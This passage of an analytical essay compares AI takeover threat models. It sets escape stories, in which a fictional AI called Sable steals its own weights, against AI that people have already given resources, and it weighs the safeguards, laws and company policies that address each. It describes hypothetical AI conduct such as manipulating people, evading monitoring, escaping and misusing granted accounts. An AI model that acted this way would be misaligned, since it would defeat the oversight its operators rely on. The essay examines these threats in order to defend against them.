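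Escape stories can also make limits on permissions look pointless, because restricting access to the payroll wouldn't stop an AI that could take over starting with nothing. Swoboda and colleagues use similar reasoning against another popular argument, which holds that people will have several checkpoints at which to stop a dangerous AI. People could refuse to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid fully automating the economy, deny it weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after the first would stop a superintelligence, because it could make money on financial markets and manipulate people without anyone granting it access.

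That is reasonable for an AI capable enough to win starting with nothing, but a reader who dismissed the later checkpoints for that reason would give up precautions that could work against the weaker agents companies use now.

The figures from Allaham and colleagues are consistent with the narrower claim. Across the six countries, the press gave the least coverage to the category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, at 9.3% of articles. But much of that category concerns individuals, such as doctors who accept an AI's output without enough scrutiny, and only some of it concerns institutions handing over authority. The low coverage may also have nothing to do with escape stories, since gradual dependence seldom produces a dramatic event for journalists to report.

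### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a distinction that bears on both forms of the claim. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

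Her example of the second kind is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has nearly destroyed rational public debate, and constant surveillance has eroded trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another let regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI plans the whole sequence, and none has to defeat humanity.

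One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending the human race. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread, but the world recovered, so it gives little reason to expect a permanent collapse.

This distinction is about how a catastrophe develops, not how much the AI owns at the start. Sable starts with few assets and spends about three years gaining power, while an AI that already controlled weapons might act in an afternoon. An accumulative catastrophe also might not be a takeover, because it could leave no human or AI in control.

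The two hypotheses nevertheless imply different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as regulators do when they look for threats to the whole financial system. A government that had heard only escape stories might build the first system without considering the second.

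If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the common distraction claim also matters less, because people working against surveillance or manipulation would be reducing existential risk as well. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues similarly that present harms could make other existential risks worse. It leaves the likelihood of each connection to later research, which matters because a weak connection would give someone worried about extinction little reason to spend money on bias.

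### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, provide a practical method for dealing with AI that people have already equipped. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, or how strong those capabilities would have to be, so Stix and colleagues recommend starting with three things that people can already observe and change:

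- the deployment context, meaning what the AI does and where it does it;
- its affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world;
- its permissions, the actions people authorise it to take with those resources.

An AI that transcribes old documents for an army has a different deployment context from one that helps choose targets. An AI that can open a social media site but isn't allowed to post there has the affordance without the permission. Affordances and permissions make up much of r, the AI's resources in the a fortiori argument. Stix and colleagues advise companies to grant only what a task requires and to consider everything a tool makes possible, not only its intended use. For example, an agent given an email account to answer customers can also use it to recruit strangers.

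They warn that society could reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI either has enough access to cause a loss of control or could obtain it by itself. People might bring this about by giving an AI too much access, or an AI might get around the limits they set. The framework therefore covers both resource-rich and minimal-asset stories. It also covers a danger that escape stories leave out. An AI that already runs a power grid could cause a disaster through a simple malfunction, whereas an AI that plots its way out of a laboratory needs a goal that conflicts with its owners' wishes.

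Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen these limits. They also argue that a society in a state of vulnerability would probably lose control eventually, partly because nobody could prove in advance that an AI would never malfunction. That is a good reason for precautions, but being unable to rule something out isn't evidence that it will probably happen.

How researchers define loss of control can favour one kind of story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats an AI's permissions and the importance of the systems it works with as major influences on the risk. By contrast, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) says that loss of control emerges only when a misaligned motive, a capability for harm and the evasion of monitoring occur together. Sable fits this definition well. An AI that did harm openly,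 in a job too important to take away from it, would not fit, because it would not need to evade monitoring.

### What laws and company policies cover

Lawmakers have mostly defined loss of control by what an AI does rather than what it owned at the start. California's Senate Bill 53, according to Stix and colleagues, counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce. A bill introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a fuller definition, which includes an AI that disobeys its instructions, subverts attempts to shut it down or "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

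The Senate bill's wording applies equally to an escaped copy and to an office agent that misuses its accounts. It is less suited to an AI that stays within the authority people have given it until they can no longer take that authority back. A final clause covers unpredictable behaviour that harms humanity, but a gradual handover of authority might be predictable.

Senate Bill 53 places its duties on the developers of advanced AI, but their customers decide much of what an agent may do once it is in use. A hospital or bank that gives an agent too much authority may never have trained a model.

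In late 2025, Stix and colleagues described company policies as relying heavily on capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, and one of Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. A company can use tests like these to learn that a model is becoming dangerous, but they don't distinguish between a model in a sealed laboratory and the same model in control of a factory.

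Resources matter more in OpenAI's policy of November 2026, because its precautions change when staff start to use a model and give it more access. OpenAI published the policy after months of dealing with escapes, so in this case at least, worrying about escape didn't stop the company from thinking about the power it entrusts to AI.

Any of these policies would be harder to apply to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Even Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because they consider it too uncertain. An inspector could find that every agent had only the permissions its task required and still miss that the agents together had left people with almost nothing to decide.

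### Safeguards against both dangers

Both dangers can be real, and people don't always have to choose which one to address. Some precautions work against both an AI that has to escape and one that people have equipped, while others help with only one.

| Safeguard | Against an AI that has to escape | Against an AI that people have equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights | Makes it harder to run a copy elsewhere | Does little while the AI works where its owner put it |
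| Cutting off the internet during training | Delays contact with helpers and services | Ends when the AI starts work |
| Granting only necessary permissions | Leaves fewer accounts and machines to exploit | Limits the damage it can do |
| Monitoring what the AI does | May reveal the attempt | May reveal misuse of authority |
| Keeping people able to do the work | Makes it cheaper to shut down compromised systems | Lets the owner take authority back |

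A company that adopts monitoring and limited permissions because of an escape story also gets some protection from the AI agents it already uses. Keeping trained staff who can take over from an AI is the easiest safeguard to neglect, because it costs money every month and its main benefit comes only if something goes wrong. Someone who has just read about Sable stealing its own weights is unlikely to think of it.

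Advocates can also answer that minimal-asset stories encourage people to think about AI that already has resources. Anyone persuaded that an AI could win with nothing should then ask what it could do with a bank account and a company's trust, which is the point of arguing a fortiori. This works for readers who take that extra step, but those who remember only the escape may feel safe as long as the AI stays on its owner's computers, even though an AI that people have put in charge would have reason to stay there.

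The ratings collected by Hoes and Gilardi can't show which reaction is more common, because they compare existential risks with immediate ones, not one kind of takeover with another. A better test would be to ask people who had read one kind of story or the other to divide a fixed budget between guarding an AI's weights and restricting its permissions. Figures on how AI companies and their customers divide their real security budgets would be even more useful.
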